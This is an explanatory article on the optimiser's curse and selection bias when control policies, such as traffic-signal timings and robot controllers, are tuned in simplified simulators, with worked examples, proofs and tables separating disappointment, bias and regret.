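# The optimiser's curse when agents are tuned in simplified simulators

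## What are simulator tuning and the optimiser's curse?

Simulator tuning means choosing how to run a system by testing the alternatives in a computer model of it and keeping the one that scores best. Engineers use it to set traffic signal timings and to design controllers for robots and water-treatment plants. The optimiser's curse is a statistical side effect of keeping the top scorer. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when each individual estimate is unbiased.

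### Tuning a junction

A city has to decide how many seconds of green each road gets at a crossroads with traffic lights. It judges a plan by average delay, the average time a vehicle loses to the lights. Trying dozens of plans on real drivers would take months and annoy them, so the city's engineers use a *simulator*, a program that predicts what would happen in the real system under a given policy. Their simulator creates cars at random moments, moves them forward second by second, holds them at red, releases them at green and adds up the lost time.

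A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent here is the signal controller. Its simplest policy repeats a fixed cycle regardless of traffic, perhaps 40 seconds of green for the main road and 20 for the side road. A more complex one uses detectors under the road to keep the light green while cars are still arriving. The *baseline* is the policy a new one has to beat, usually the timings already installed.

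Tuning is then a loop. The engineers propose a *candidate* (one of the policies or settings under comparison), run the simulator on it, record the delay, and use the scores so far to propose another. At the end they keep the best one. They can generate candidates simply by working through a grid of green times. They can also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, and which may involve years of simulated traffic. This difference matters less for the optimiser's curse than one might expect, because either way the final policy is chosen for its high score.

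Suppose the baseline gives 40 seconds of delay in the simulator and the winning candidate gives 34, a *simulated gain* of six seconds. The city then installs the new plan, measures the street before and after, and finds that delay fell from 43 seconds to 41, a *deployed gain* of two seconds. The four-second shortfall could have more than one cause.

Luck is one of them. The simulated cars arrive at random, so a plan's score depends partly on the traffic in that run. More runs would average this out, but they would not reduce *misspecification*, which is error in the simulator's structure or parameters, such as simulated drivers who pull away faster than real ones. The program may also leave out a limit that applies at the real junction, like a minimum green time long enough for a pedestrian to cross. With such an *omitted constraint*, the search can produce a plan that nobody could legally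 install. The city would have to put the minimum back and tune again, and whatever improvement remains after that is the *retuned gain*. Field trials are expensive, so researchers often check a tuned policy on a *reference simulator* instead, a more detailed program that stands in for reality.

### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They were writing about decision analysis, where a consultant estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest figure. By an alternative's "true value" they mean the figure that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing would arrive at. The consultant's estimates are noisy versions of it. Smith and Winkler assume that the noise is unbiased, so that for any one alternative the errors average out to zero over many repetitions. In symbols, if alternative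 *i* has true value μ_i and estimate V_i, then

$$E[V_i - \mu_i] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Now let *i\** be the alternative with the highest estimate. For that one,

$$E[V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] \ge 0,$$

and the inequality is strict whenever noise can change which alternative comes out on top. Smith and Winkler call this quantity the expected disappointment. A decision maker who always takes the highest estimate should expect to be let down on average, although no single estimate leans either way.

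Their smallest example has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the chosen alternative is still worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The highest estimate is usually positive because it falls below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduce the example and compare the highest estimate to the best grade out of several exams.

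Suppose three signal plans would all give exactly 40 seconds of delay on the street, and the simulator scores each with a random error with a standard deviation of two seconds. The engineers choose the plan with the lowest simulated delay, which will average about 38.3 seconds. They can then report a gain of 1.7 seconds even though the plans perform identically. This false gain grows with the number of candidates.

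### Oil leases, job candidates and small robots

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described a version of the optimiser's curse in 1971, before it had that name (Thaler, 1988, *The Winner's Curse*). When several companies bid for the right to drill on the same tract, each has its own experts' estimate of the oil. The estimates may well be right on average, but the company whose experts guessed highest is the most likely to win. Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth, or the tract may be worth less than the winner's experts estimated, even if the company still makes a profit.

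The effect is easy to produce in a classroom. Thaler reports 48 auctions in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold business students jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners overpaid by about $2 on average.

The milder kind of curse, in which the prize is worth less than estimated, is the one closest to tuning. An auction has many estimators and one object, while a tuning loop has one estimator and many objects, but in both someone acts on the most favourable estimate. In 1984 Harrison and March extended the idea from auctions to decisions in general, calling it "postdecision surprise". In Thaler's summary, they showed that outcomes will systematically fall short of expectations for any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of academic hiring,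 where the more candidates a department interviews, the better its new professor will be, but the more likely that professor is to fall short of the department's expectations. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the winner's curse, post-decision surprise and the optimiser's curse as names for the same problem, and as a case of regression to the mean.

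Roboticists worried about a similar but not identical problem, the "reality gap" between simulated robots and real ones. In 1992 Rodney Brooks thought it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well in simulation would completely fail on real machines. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this on the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across. They built a simulator from careful measurements of the robot, then used artificial evolution, a search that breeds new controllers from high-scoring ones, to produce small neural networks for avoiding obstacles and for seeking a light. They evolved networks with no simulated noise, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. Then they loaded the networks onto the robot and scored by eye, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

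| Noise in the simulator | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These are averages of five subjective marks each, so the exact figures mean little, and the individual failures are more informative. One controller evolved without noise turned exactly ninety degrees every time, which took it around the simulated arena repeatedly and earned it a high score. The real robot never turns through exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and, because its network was blind on one side, ran into things. By contrast, a light-seeker evolved with double noise relied on the extra noise to push both of its light sensors over a threshold at once, so in the less noisy real world it jittered on the spot.

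More simulation runs would not have revealed the problem with either controller, because both were good policies for the simulated world. In Smith and Winkler's three-option example, the estimates are unbiased and the winner is the option whose estimate came out highest by chance. Here the estimates were biased, and the search had found policies that scored well because of that bias.

### An inflated score, a wrong choice and a rosy simulator

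People often conflate three complaints when a tuned policy disappoints. The optimiser's curse covers only one of them, that the policy's score was too high. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes clear in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse doesn't mean the decision was bad. Picking the option with the higher estimated payoff can be the right decision, even though the estimate for that option will be too optimistic.

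Whether the choice was wrong depends on its *regret*, the value lost by using the selected policy instead of the best available one. Smith and Winkler's second example distinguishes regret from disappointment. They give three alternatives true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, fix the standard deviation of the noise at one, and vary the separation Δ. The disappointment figures in the 2006 paper understate the problem because of a programming error, so the values below come from Smith and Winkler's correction of February 2007.

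| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

With no separation, the score is most inflated, but the regret is zero because the three options are identical. At a separation of one, the choice is wrong 27% of the time and each mistake loses one or two units, so the regret averages at least 0.27. At a separation of three, the regret is well below 0.1 because noise rarely lifts another option's score above the best one's. As the options move apart, regret therefore rises and then falls while disappointment only falls, so a large gap between the promised and actual results is poor evidence of a bad choice.

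Which of these matters depends on how the city will use the number. If it will retime the junction anyway and only needs the best plan, an inflated score does little harm. The inflation matters if the city is deciding whether a six-second cut in delay justifies the price of new controllers. The comparison with the baseline also favours the winning candidate, which was selected for its high score, whereas the old timings were included only because they were already in use.

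The remaining complaint is that the simulator makes every plan look better than it is. Suppose it contains no lorries, which takes three seconds off every plan's delay. Each plan then has a *sim-to-real gap*, a difference between its performance in simulation and in reality, of three seconds. The ranking of the plans stays the same, and so does the gain, because the three seconds cancel when one delay is subtracted from the other. Smith and Winkler make a related point about shared errors. Suppose two alternatives are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner looks too good on average. If the two errors always move together, the winner is overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so the optimiser's curse disappears.

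The invented junction shows how to separate a simulator's general optimism from the other causes of a gap. The baseline plan had a delay of 40 seconds in the simulator and 43 on the street, a gap of three. The tuned plan had 34 and 41, a gap of seven. Three of those seven seconds are optimism that applies to both plans, and the other four are simulated improvement that did not appear on the street. Someone who had measured only the tuned plan could not divide the seven seconds this way.

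### When a simulated score is a promise

Much published RL research uses simulators with no intention of deploying the resulting policy. In the position paper *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that the field confuses two goals. Some researchers want the best possible policy for a particular simulator, as with a program that plays Go. Others use a simulator, such as an Atari game, as a stand-in for studying how an algorithm would learn while deployed in the real world. Researchers with the second goal should give up conveniences the real world doesn't offer, such as running many copies of the environment at once or resetting it to an earlier moment. Vandergrift and colleagues treat cases like the junction, where engineers train a policy in simulation and then deploy it, as a third use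 called sim2real.

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a blog post by Nan Jiang (2025), makes a distinction that is more useful here. Jiang had advised a colleague to build a simulator for a project on wireless networks, and the colleague objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a huge research project in itself. The colleague was thinking of what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a close replica of the real system, used to tune a policy that is then deployed directly. Jiang, whereas, wanted a "vibe simulator", a rough sandbox for checking that the data collection, the learning algorithm and the evaluation work together. The sandbox policy is disposable, and the engineers later train the real one on real data.

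Only results from a digital twin are meant to predict how the real system will perform. When a new algorithm cuts delay by some percentage on a benchmark network of simulated junctions, the result is evidence about the algorithm rather than a forecast for any particular street. Selection affects benchmark scores too. Vandergrift and colleagues describe how researchers commonly try many settings of an algorithm, keep the best and discard the other trials, and how those who want to solve a simulator save the best policy seen during training. If the runs used to pick the policy also supply its published score, that score is the largest of many noisy estimates, as in the three-option example. On a benchmark, the inflated score distorts a comparison between algorithms, but with a digital twin it becomes a forecast on which a city may spend money.

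Forecasts of this sort are common, and they can be badly wrong. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked at 55 papers from the past decade of the journal *Management Science* that report how much a data-driven policy would improve on the existing one. All but two used a predictive model to estimate the outcomes of decisions that nobody had taken. These are statistical models fitted to past records, not traffic simulations, but they serve the same purpose as the city's simulator and carry the same danger when one model is used both to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

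To see how large the error could get, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. In their version, no assignment rule could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range that published studies had claimed for real refugee data. The real gains could nonetheless be above zero. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, the team behind one of those studies re-estimated the benefit without relying on a predictive model, and Bastani and colleagues say the new estimates do establish a gain.

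## Why is the best simulated score too high even when the errors are unbiased?

The refugee estimates could go wrong because the predictive model was wrong. But even a perfect model will overstate the winning plan's value if each score comes from a limited number of random runs. To isolate this effect, suppose the junction simulator is correctly specified. A plan's score is then its true value plus noise that averages out to zero.

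### The inequality

As before, candidate *i* has true value μ_i and score V_i, with E[V_i] = μ_i. Higher values are better, so for a traffic plan the value could be the reduction in delay. Let *m* be the candidate with the highest true value. The proof doesn't require knowing which candidate this is.

In any batch of simulator runs, the highest score is at least as high as *m*'s score, simply because *m* is one of the candidates:

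$$\max_i V_i \ge V_m.$$

This is true in every batch, so it is also true on average:

$$E\big[\max_i V_i\big] \ge E[V_m] = \mu_m = \max_i \mu_i.$$

The expected maximum of the scores is at least the maximum of their expectations. Textbooks usually prove this with Jensen's inequality, since the maximum is a convex function. The result doesn't require the noise to be normal, the errors to be independent, or all candidates to be equally noisy.

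The two sides differ by the average of max V_i − V_m, which is never negative, so they are equal only if *m* always gets the top score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows that this can happen when the noise is bounded. If no plan's score can be off by more than two seconds and the best plan leads by more than four, the errors can't change the winner and the excess is zero. Normal noise is unbounded, so the inequality is always strict, although the excess is negligible when the lead is large enough.

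### Bias plus regret

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this inequality to robots. They use *domain randomisation*, which means training a policy across many versions of a simulator whose parameters (masses, friction coefficients, time delays) vary at random. Write ξ for one setting of the parameters and J(θ, ξ) for the reward that policy θ earns on average in that version. Ideally the search would maximise J(θ) = E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)], the average over every possible version. In practice it has *n* of them and maximises

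$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i).$$

The *simulation optimisation bias* is the amount by which the best score on *n* versions exceeds, on average, the best that any policy could achieve over all versions:

$$b = E_\xi\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta E_\xi\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \ge 0.$$

Muratore and colleagues call this "always positive", but their proof gives "never negative", for the reason just explained.

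They illustrate it with a passenger in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and wants to set the spring so that the average shot goes as low as possible. With 30 randomly drawn planets to tune on, the best simulated average is still about 0.9 metres lower than any setting can really achieve. More draws shrink the bias. An average over *n* + 1 versions is also the average of the *n* + 1 smaller averages, each leaving one version out. Choosing a separate policy for each smaller set scores at least as well as choosing one policy for all of them, so the best score cannot rise, on average, as the set grows.

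The same paper defines the *optimality gap* of a policy as max J − J(θ), the reward lost by using θ instead of the best policy. This is regret under another name. Disappointment, bias and regret fit together if one adds and subtracts the best candidate's true value:

$$\underbrace{V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}}_{\text{disappointment}} = \underbrace{(V_{i^*} - \mu_m)}_{\text{averages to the bias}} + \underbrace{(\mu_m - \mu_{i^*})}_{\text{regret}}.$$

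On average, disappointment equals the simulation optimisation bias plus the regret of the chosen policy. The winning score tends to exceed even the best candidate's true performance, and the winner may not be the best candidate. Neither term can be negative on average, so this also proves Smith and Winkler's result. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the same identity for online experiments, where a company tries several versions of a web page and keeps the best. They call the bias the "global" winner's curse and the disappointment the "selective" one. Muratore and colleagues treat the bias *b* as the overestimate of the policy's performance, but unless the regret is zero, the tuned policy will fall short of its score by more than *b* on average.

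Smith and Winkler's example of three alternatives a distance Δ apart shows how the split changes.

| Separation Δ | Simulation optimisation bias | Regret | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The last column again uses the corrected figures, which Smith and Winkler issued after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed a problem. The bias column contains the numbers that the 2006 paper printed as the disappointment. Smith and Winkler say only that their simulation model contained an error, but a direct calculation of the bias matches the withdrawn numbers to within about 0.01. Most likely their program subtracted the true value of the best alternative instead of the true value of the chosen one, and so left out the regret. The old figures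 still appear in places such as Ben-Haim's lecture notes, and they make the curse seem to fade much faster than it does. At a separation of 1.6, the correct figure is more than three times the withdrawn one.

When the options are far apart, nearly all of the disappointment comes from the rare occasions when the wrong one wins.

### The same distribution

The formula for *b* covers only simulated performance, since J(θ) is the policy's average over all versions of the simulator. Applying the result to a real robot requires assuming that reality is one more draw from the distribution that supplied the training versions. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) state this condition explicitly in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, where the bias describes transfer to a target "originating from the same distribution". The 2019 paper is less clear, because it introduces the bias by describing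 an optimiser that exploits modelling errors, but the formula has no term for those errors.

A fuller account of the gap for a tuned policy θ̂ would be

$$\hat J_n(\hat\theta) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\theta) = \big[\hat J_n(\hat\theta) - J(\hat\theta)\big] + \big[J(\hat\theta) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\theta)\big].$$

Adding more simulator versions shrinks the first bracket, which is the error from finite sampling, but not the second, which is the error from misspecification. A city could randomise arrival rates and drivers' acceleration across a thousand versions of its junction. If none of them includes pedestrians, the tuned plan may do just as well on another such version and still be impossible to install. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case with no noise, in which a fitted model gives its top-ranked option a score close to the true value of the best option, although the top-ranked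 option is worth nothing. The rest of this section covers only the first bracket.

### Ten candidates, then a hundred

To see how large the effect is when the candidates really do differ, suppose their true gains over the baseline follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so half of them are worse than what the city already has. The simulator adds independent normal noise with the same standard deviation. Variances add, so the simulated gains have a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.83 points.

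The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, and the highest of a hundred averages 2.51. These are half the expected distances between the highest and lowest draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists as 3.078 for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred. Multiplying the averages by 2.83 gives the winner's average simulated gain, about 4.4% with ten candidates and 7.1% with a hundred.

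To find what the winner delivers, write G for a candidate's true gain, with variance τ², and V = G + ε for its simulated gain, where the noise ε has variance σ². Take the fraction

$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

and look at the remainder R = G − λV. Its covariance with the score is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R, V) = \tau^2 - \lambda(\tau^2 + \sigma^2) = 0.$$

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so a candidate's score reveals nothing about its R. Since R averages zero overall, it still averages zero among winners, however fierce the competition. Therefore

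$$E[G \mid V] = \lambda V.$$

The share of the simulated gain that survives is the true variance divided by the total variance. Here that is 4/8, or one half.

| Candidates | Winner reports | Best candidate's true gain | Winner delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

The middle column splits the disappointment as before. With ten candidates, the disappointment of 2.2 points is about 1.3 of bias and 0.9 of regret. Trying another ninety candidates was worthwhile, because it gave the city a plan that is 1.4 points better. But the forecast rose by 2.7 points, so the disappointment grew as well.

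When computing time is limited, testing more candidates can lead to a better choice but a less accurate score. Suppose the engineers have time for 40 runs. If they run ten candidates four times each, averaging cuts the noise variance from 4 to 1, λ rises to 4/5, and the winner scores 3.4% in the simulator and achieves 2.8% on the street. If they run forty candidates once each, the winner scores 6.1% and achieves 3.1%. Under these assumptions, the second plan gives a better result on the street, but its score overstates that result by much more.

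The halving depends on the candidates averaging no gain. In general, scores shrink towards the average candidate. If the typical candidate is one percentage point worse than the baseline, which is plausible when engineers have been adjusting the baseline timings for years, the winner of ten reports about 3.4% and delivers 1.2%, or about a third of the reported gain. The ratio also depends on τ², which nobody observes directly. The usual correction, shrinkage, multiplies by λ, but *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, points out that someone who overestimates the spread of true values will still be disappointed after applying it.

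### What makes the excess bigger or smaller

**Number of candidates.** The excess grows with the number of candidates, but slowly. With identical candidates and independent normal noise, it is 0.56 standard deviations for two, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, and it takes nearly 600 to double that last figure. There is a simple upper limit on it. The disappointment is just the winner's own error, which can't exceed the largest error among all K candidates. If the errors have tails no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, then for any positive *t*

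$$e^{t\,E[\max \varepsilon_i]} \le E\big[e^{t \max \varepsilon_i}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} E\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big] \le K e^{t^2 s^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the best *t* gives

$$E[V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] \le s\sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

The limit is loose for small searches (2.15 standard deviations for ten candidates, against an actual 1.54), but it holds whether or not the errors are independent, and it can be calculated without knowing the true values. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, use it to decide how far to trust their own tuning. They had one language model repeatedly rewrite the prompts, tools and control code around another, and kept the edits that scored best on 48 travel-planning tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the score from a single run typically had a standard deviation of 0.023. With between 10 and about 30 candidates, selection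 alone could add up to 0.05 to 0.06, more than the 0.035 difference they were prepared to treat as real. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the limit, and they also measured each accepted edit again before comparing anything else with it.

That last precaution matters because many tuning loops skip it. They store the current champion's score and replace the champion when a newcomer beats it, so a lucky score stays on record and the stored number can only go up. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) shows that with normal noise it goes up forever, whether or not the candidates improve. In an exploratory run in which a language model proposed the candidates, the stored score overstated true quality by up to three times the gain from using a larger test sample. The stored score is therefore useless as a forecast, but it is still fine for running the search. In Li's simulations,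 storing scores beat re-scoring both candidates at every budget, because re-scoring takes two evaluations per step, although it had no lead in the language-model run.

Plans whose green times differ by only a second or two will score too high in the same runs. If any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ, each error splits into a shared part, which raises or lowers every score equally and so can't affect the ranking, and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Only the individual part causes selection bias, and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, that is half of σ. In the normal example, the best-scoring of ten candidates would then score 3.4% and deliver 2.8%, the same as if the engineers had run each candidate four times.

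Real searches often include clusters of near-identical candidates and a few outliers. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), which studies trading strategies picked for their performance on past prices, accounts for this with an "effective" number of distinct candidates, and finds that the inflation grows with the square root of that number's logarithm. The number of simulator runs alone is therefore a poor guide to how inflated the winner's score is. Errors can also be negatively correlated, which increases the inflation. A run with unusually heavy traffic on the main road gives too high a score to a plan that favours that road and too low a score to one that favours the side road. Unusually light traffic does the reverse, so one of the two plans looks good either way.

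Engineers can create positive correlation by giving every plan the same simulated cars at the same moments. Simulation specialists have used this method, called common random numbers, since the 1950s. Muratore, Gienger and Peters used it to compare two policies, synchronising the random seeds so that both faced the same starting states and sensor noise. The baseline should get the same cars too, because subtracting a baseline score obtained in a separate run removes none of the bias and adds some noise.

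Shared seeds don't entirely remove the bias. If every candidate is tested on the same simulated morning, a flexible search can fit its plan to that morning, including the platoon of cars that happens to arrive at 8:14. De la Pena and colleagues find that the winner's average score is still too high when models are scored on one shared set of data. If the candidates are equally good and the noise is normal, the excess falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many mornings.

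Disappointment shrinks as the candidates' true values move apart, but late in a search the finalists tend to be nearly tied, because an optimiser proposes new candidates close to the ones that scored well. The finalists also tend to share their errors, which reduces disappointment. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

### Rare, enormous errors

With normal noise, more searching always brings some real improvement, because the noise has thin tails. Take the normal example again, but suppose that one run in a hundred has a glitch, perhaps because two simulated cars jam in the middle of the junction, and that the glitch adds or subtracts 30 points with equal probability. The errors are still unbiased. With ten candidates, there is about a 5% chance that a lucky glitch determines the winner, and the winner's real improvement averages 2.1%. With a hundred candidates, the chance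 is 39% and the average real improvement is only slightly higher, at 2.2%. With a thousand, a lucky glitch almost certainly determines the winner. The winner's simulated improvement is then about 33%, but its real improvement is roughly 1.5%, less than with ten candidates.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives an exact expression for what is going on. Rank candidates by score from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true value of those at rank *u*. The best-scoring of N independent candidates then has an expected true value of

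$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As N grows, the weight N u^{N−1} concentrates near *u* = 1. With a hundred candidates, the winner's average rank is already 0.99, so the value of a long search depends almost entirely on the top of the score range. With normal noise, Q keeps rising there. In the glitch example, Q rises until the top 0.5% of scores, where the lucky glitches are, and then drops back to an average of zero.

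*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that raising the score threshold raises the expected true value without limit if the errors are independent of the true values and have thin enough tails, as normal errors do, and the true values have no upper limit. This can fail when the errors follow a power law, under which huge values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the true gains are normal, a very high score then almost always means a very large error, and the candidates that clear a high enough threshold are no better on average than ones picked at random. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), power-law errors can even make the measure negatively correlated with the goal, at which point further optimisation does harm.

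Whether a simulator's errors are thin-tailed has to be tested, and this is hard to do by random sampling. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes the same problem in tests of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. Random answers rarely get extreme scores, so the experiments also searched directly for text that one of the models would score very highly. A city that checks its simulator on a few hundred random signal plans has the same difficulty. The errors may look thin-tailed in that sample, but the optimiser will be choosing among plans with much more extreme scores.

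## What changes when the simulator is wrong or leaves out a constraint?

A missing constraint can only raise a plan's score, whereas the glitches in the last example were as likely to lower it as to raise it. If the simulator doesn't enforce a minimum green time, plans that break the minimum get credit for something they could never do on the street, and no plan is unfairly penalised. To isolate this effect, suppose the simulator has no noise, so each plan has one exact simulated value.

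### A larger set has a higher maximum

Let Π be the set of policies that the real system allows and Π⁺ the set that the simulator allows. Removing a rule never forbids anything, so Π⁺ contains everything in Π and usually more. Suppose also that the simulator gives the correct value J(π) for every policy that obeys the missing rule. The best policy in Π is still available in Π⁺, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi^+} J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

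Mathematicians call the easier problem a *relaxation* of the harder one. They often solve a relaxation on purpose because its optimum is a guaranteed upper limit on the original optimum, but it is a mistake to read that limit as a forecast.

The baseline already runs on the street, so it obeys the rule and has the same value in both problems. Subtracting that value from both sides shows that the simulated gain is at least as large as the best gain available in reality. This inequality always holds, whereas the corresponding one for noise holds only on average. The two sides are equal if one of the simulator's best policies obeys the missing rule, in which case it is also the best legal policy. An engineer who suspects a missing limit can therefore start by checking whether the winning policy breaks it, although this works only for limits that somebody has thought of.

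Some omissions also change the simulated scores of legal policies. Real traffic lights waste a few seconds at every change, and a simulator that leaves this out scores the installed plan too high as well. The simulated optimum is still at least as high as the real one, provided that the simulator never undervalues a legal policy. But because the installed plan's score is also inflated, the simulated *gain* over it can be larger or smaller than the real one.

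### Three gains

Measuring the damage takes three numbers, all relative to the baseline π₀. Let π_s be the policy that scores highest in the simulator and π_r the policy that scores highest after someone restores the constraint and tunes again.

$$\begin{aligned}
S &= J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_s) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_0) && \text{(simulated gain)}\\
E &= J(\pi_s) - J(\pi_0) && \text{(same policy, constraint enforced)}\\
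R &= J(\pi_r) - J(\pi_0) && \text{(retuned gain)}
\end{aligned}$$

If the constraint is the only thing the simulator gets wrong, E is the deployed gain. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$S - E = (S - R) + (R - E).$$

Retuning recovers R − E, the regret from keeping the old winner. This difference can't be negative if the second search finds the best legal policy. Retuning can't recover S − R, because that improvement was available only without the constraint. The split has the same form as the earlier identity in which disappointment equals bias plus regret.

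E also depends on how the real system handles an illegal command. Many signal controllers override it and hold the light green until the minimum has passed. If the controller rejects the whole plan, the baseline stays in place and E is zero.

### A junction that switches for free

In one example, two equally busy one-way roads cross at a set of traffic lights. Cars arrive on each road at a rate *v*, and queued cars leave at a rate *s* when the light is green. The flow ratio *v*/*s* is 0.3, so each road needs a green light at least 30% of the time.

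During a red of *r* seconds, *vr* cars queue up. When the light turns green, the queue shrinks at a rate of *s* − *v* and takes *vr*/(*s* − *v*) seconds to clear. A graph of queue length against time is therefore a triangle, and its area is the total time that drivers spend waiting. Dividing this area by the *vC* cars that arrive in a cycle of *C* seconds gives the average delay:

$$d = \frac{C\,(r/C)^2}{2\,(1 - v/s)}.$$

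This is the uniform-delay formula from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard American reference, as given in the University of Idaho's *Maximum Green Time, Cycle Length, and Delay*.

If switching takes no time, each road is red for half the cycle and the formula reduces to *d* = *C*/5.6. The baseline cycle of 60 seconds gives a delay of 10.7 seconds, and a 20-second cycle gives 3.6, a cut of 67%. In this simulator, the delay keeps falling towards zero as the cycle gets shorter, so the search will choose the shortest cycle the programmer allows.

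On the street, every change needs a yellow light and a moment when all the lights are red. The Idaho text allows five seconds for this, or ten seconds per cycle with two roads. That leaves 83% of a 60-second cycle as green time and 67% of a 30-second one. In a 20-second cycle only half is left, so each road gets five seconds of green, which is 25% of the cycle instead of the 30% it needs. If a queue discharges at 1,800 cars an hour, that 30% corresponds to 540 cars an hour arriving on each road, but only 450 get through. After an hour, 90 cars are waiting on each road, and a driver who joins the queue waits about 12 minutes.

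Retuning with the lost time restored recovers much of the gain. A 30-second cycle then has a delay of 9.5 seconds, 35% less than the 14.6 seconds of the 60-second baseline.

Calibrating the simulator against the street can leave the error in place. The baseline is the only plan anyone has measured, and its delay is 14.6 seconds on the street but 10.7 in the simulator. Engineers could make the two figures match by raising the simulated flow ratio to about 0.49. Simulated delay would still be proportional to cycle length, so the 20-second plan would still appear to cut it by 67%, and the apparent saving would grow from 7.1 to 9.7 seconds.

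### The next omission

The 35% is also too optimistic, because the uniform-delay formula assumes evenly spaced cars and no queue left over from the previous green. Rouphail, Tarko and Li, in *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*, consider such models suitable for traffic up to about half of a junction's capacity. This junction runs at 72% of capacity with a 60-second cycle and 90% with a 30-second one. Because arrivals are random, in some cycles more cars arrive than the green can serve, and at 90% the leftover queue takes a long time to clear.

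Rouphail and colleagues also give a formula that F. V. Webster published in 1958 to allow for this. If *x* is the share of capacity in use and *q* the number of cars arriving per second, random arrivals add roughly

$$\frac{x^2}{2q(1-x)}$$

seconds of delay, less a small correction that Webster fitted to simulations. The extra delay becomes enormous as *x* approaches one. With the same discharge rate as before, the 30-second cycle now has a delay of 31.7 seconds against 18.4 for the baseline, so the "improved" plan is much worse than the one it replaces. The best cycle is about 48 seconds, with a delay of 17.6 seconds, a cut of 4%.

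The table compares these cases with a simpler one, in which switching really is free but pedestrians need at least 15 seconds of green on each road.

| Missing from the simulator | Simulated gain | Same plan, constraint enforced | Retuned gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-second minimum green | 7.1 s | 5.4 s | 5.4 s |
| 5 seconds lost per change | 7.1 s | Queues keep growing | 5.1 s |
| 5 seconds lost per change, with random arrivals in every column | 6.9 s | Queues keep growing | 0.8 s |

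In the first row, the controller extends each ten-second green to 15 seconds, which produces a 30-second cycle. This is already the best legal plan, so retuning does not improve on it. In the other two rows, retuning turns a gridlocked junction into a working one.

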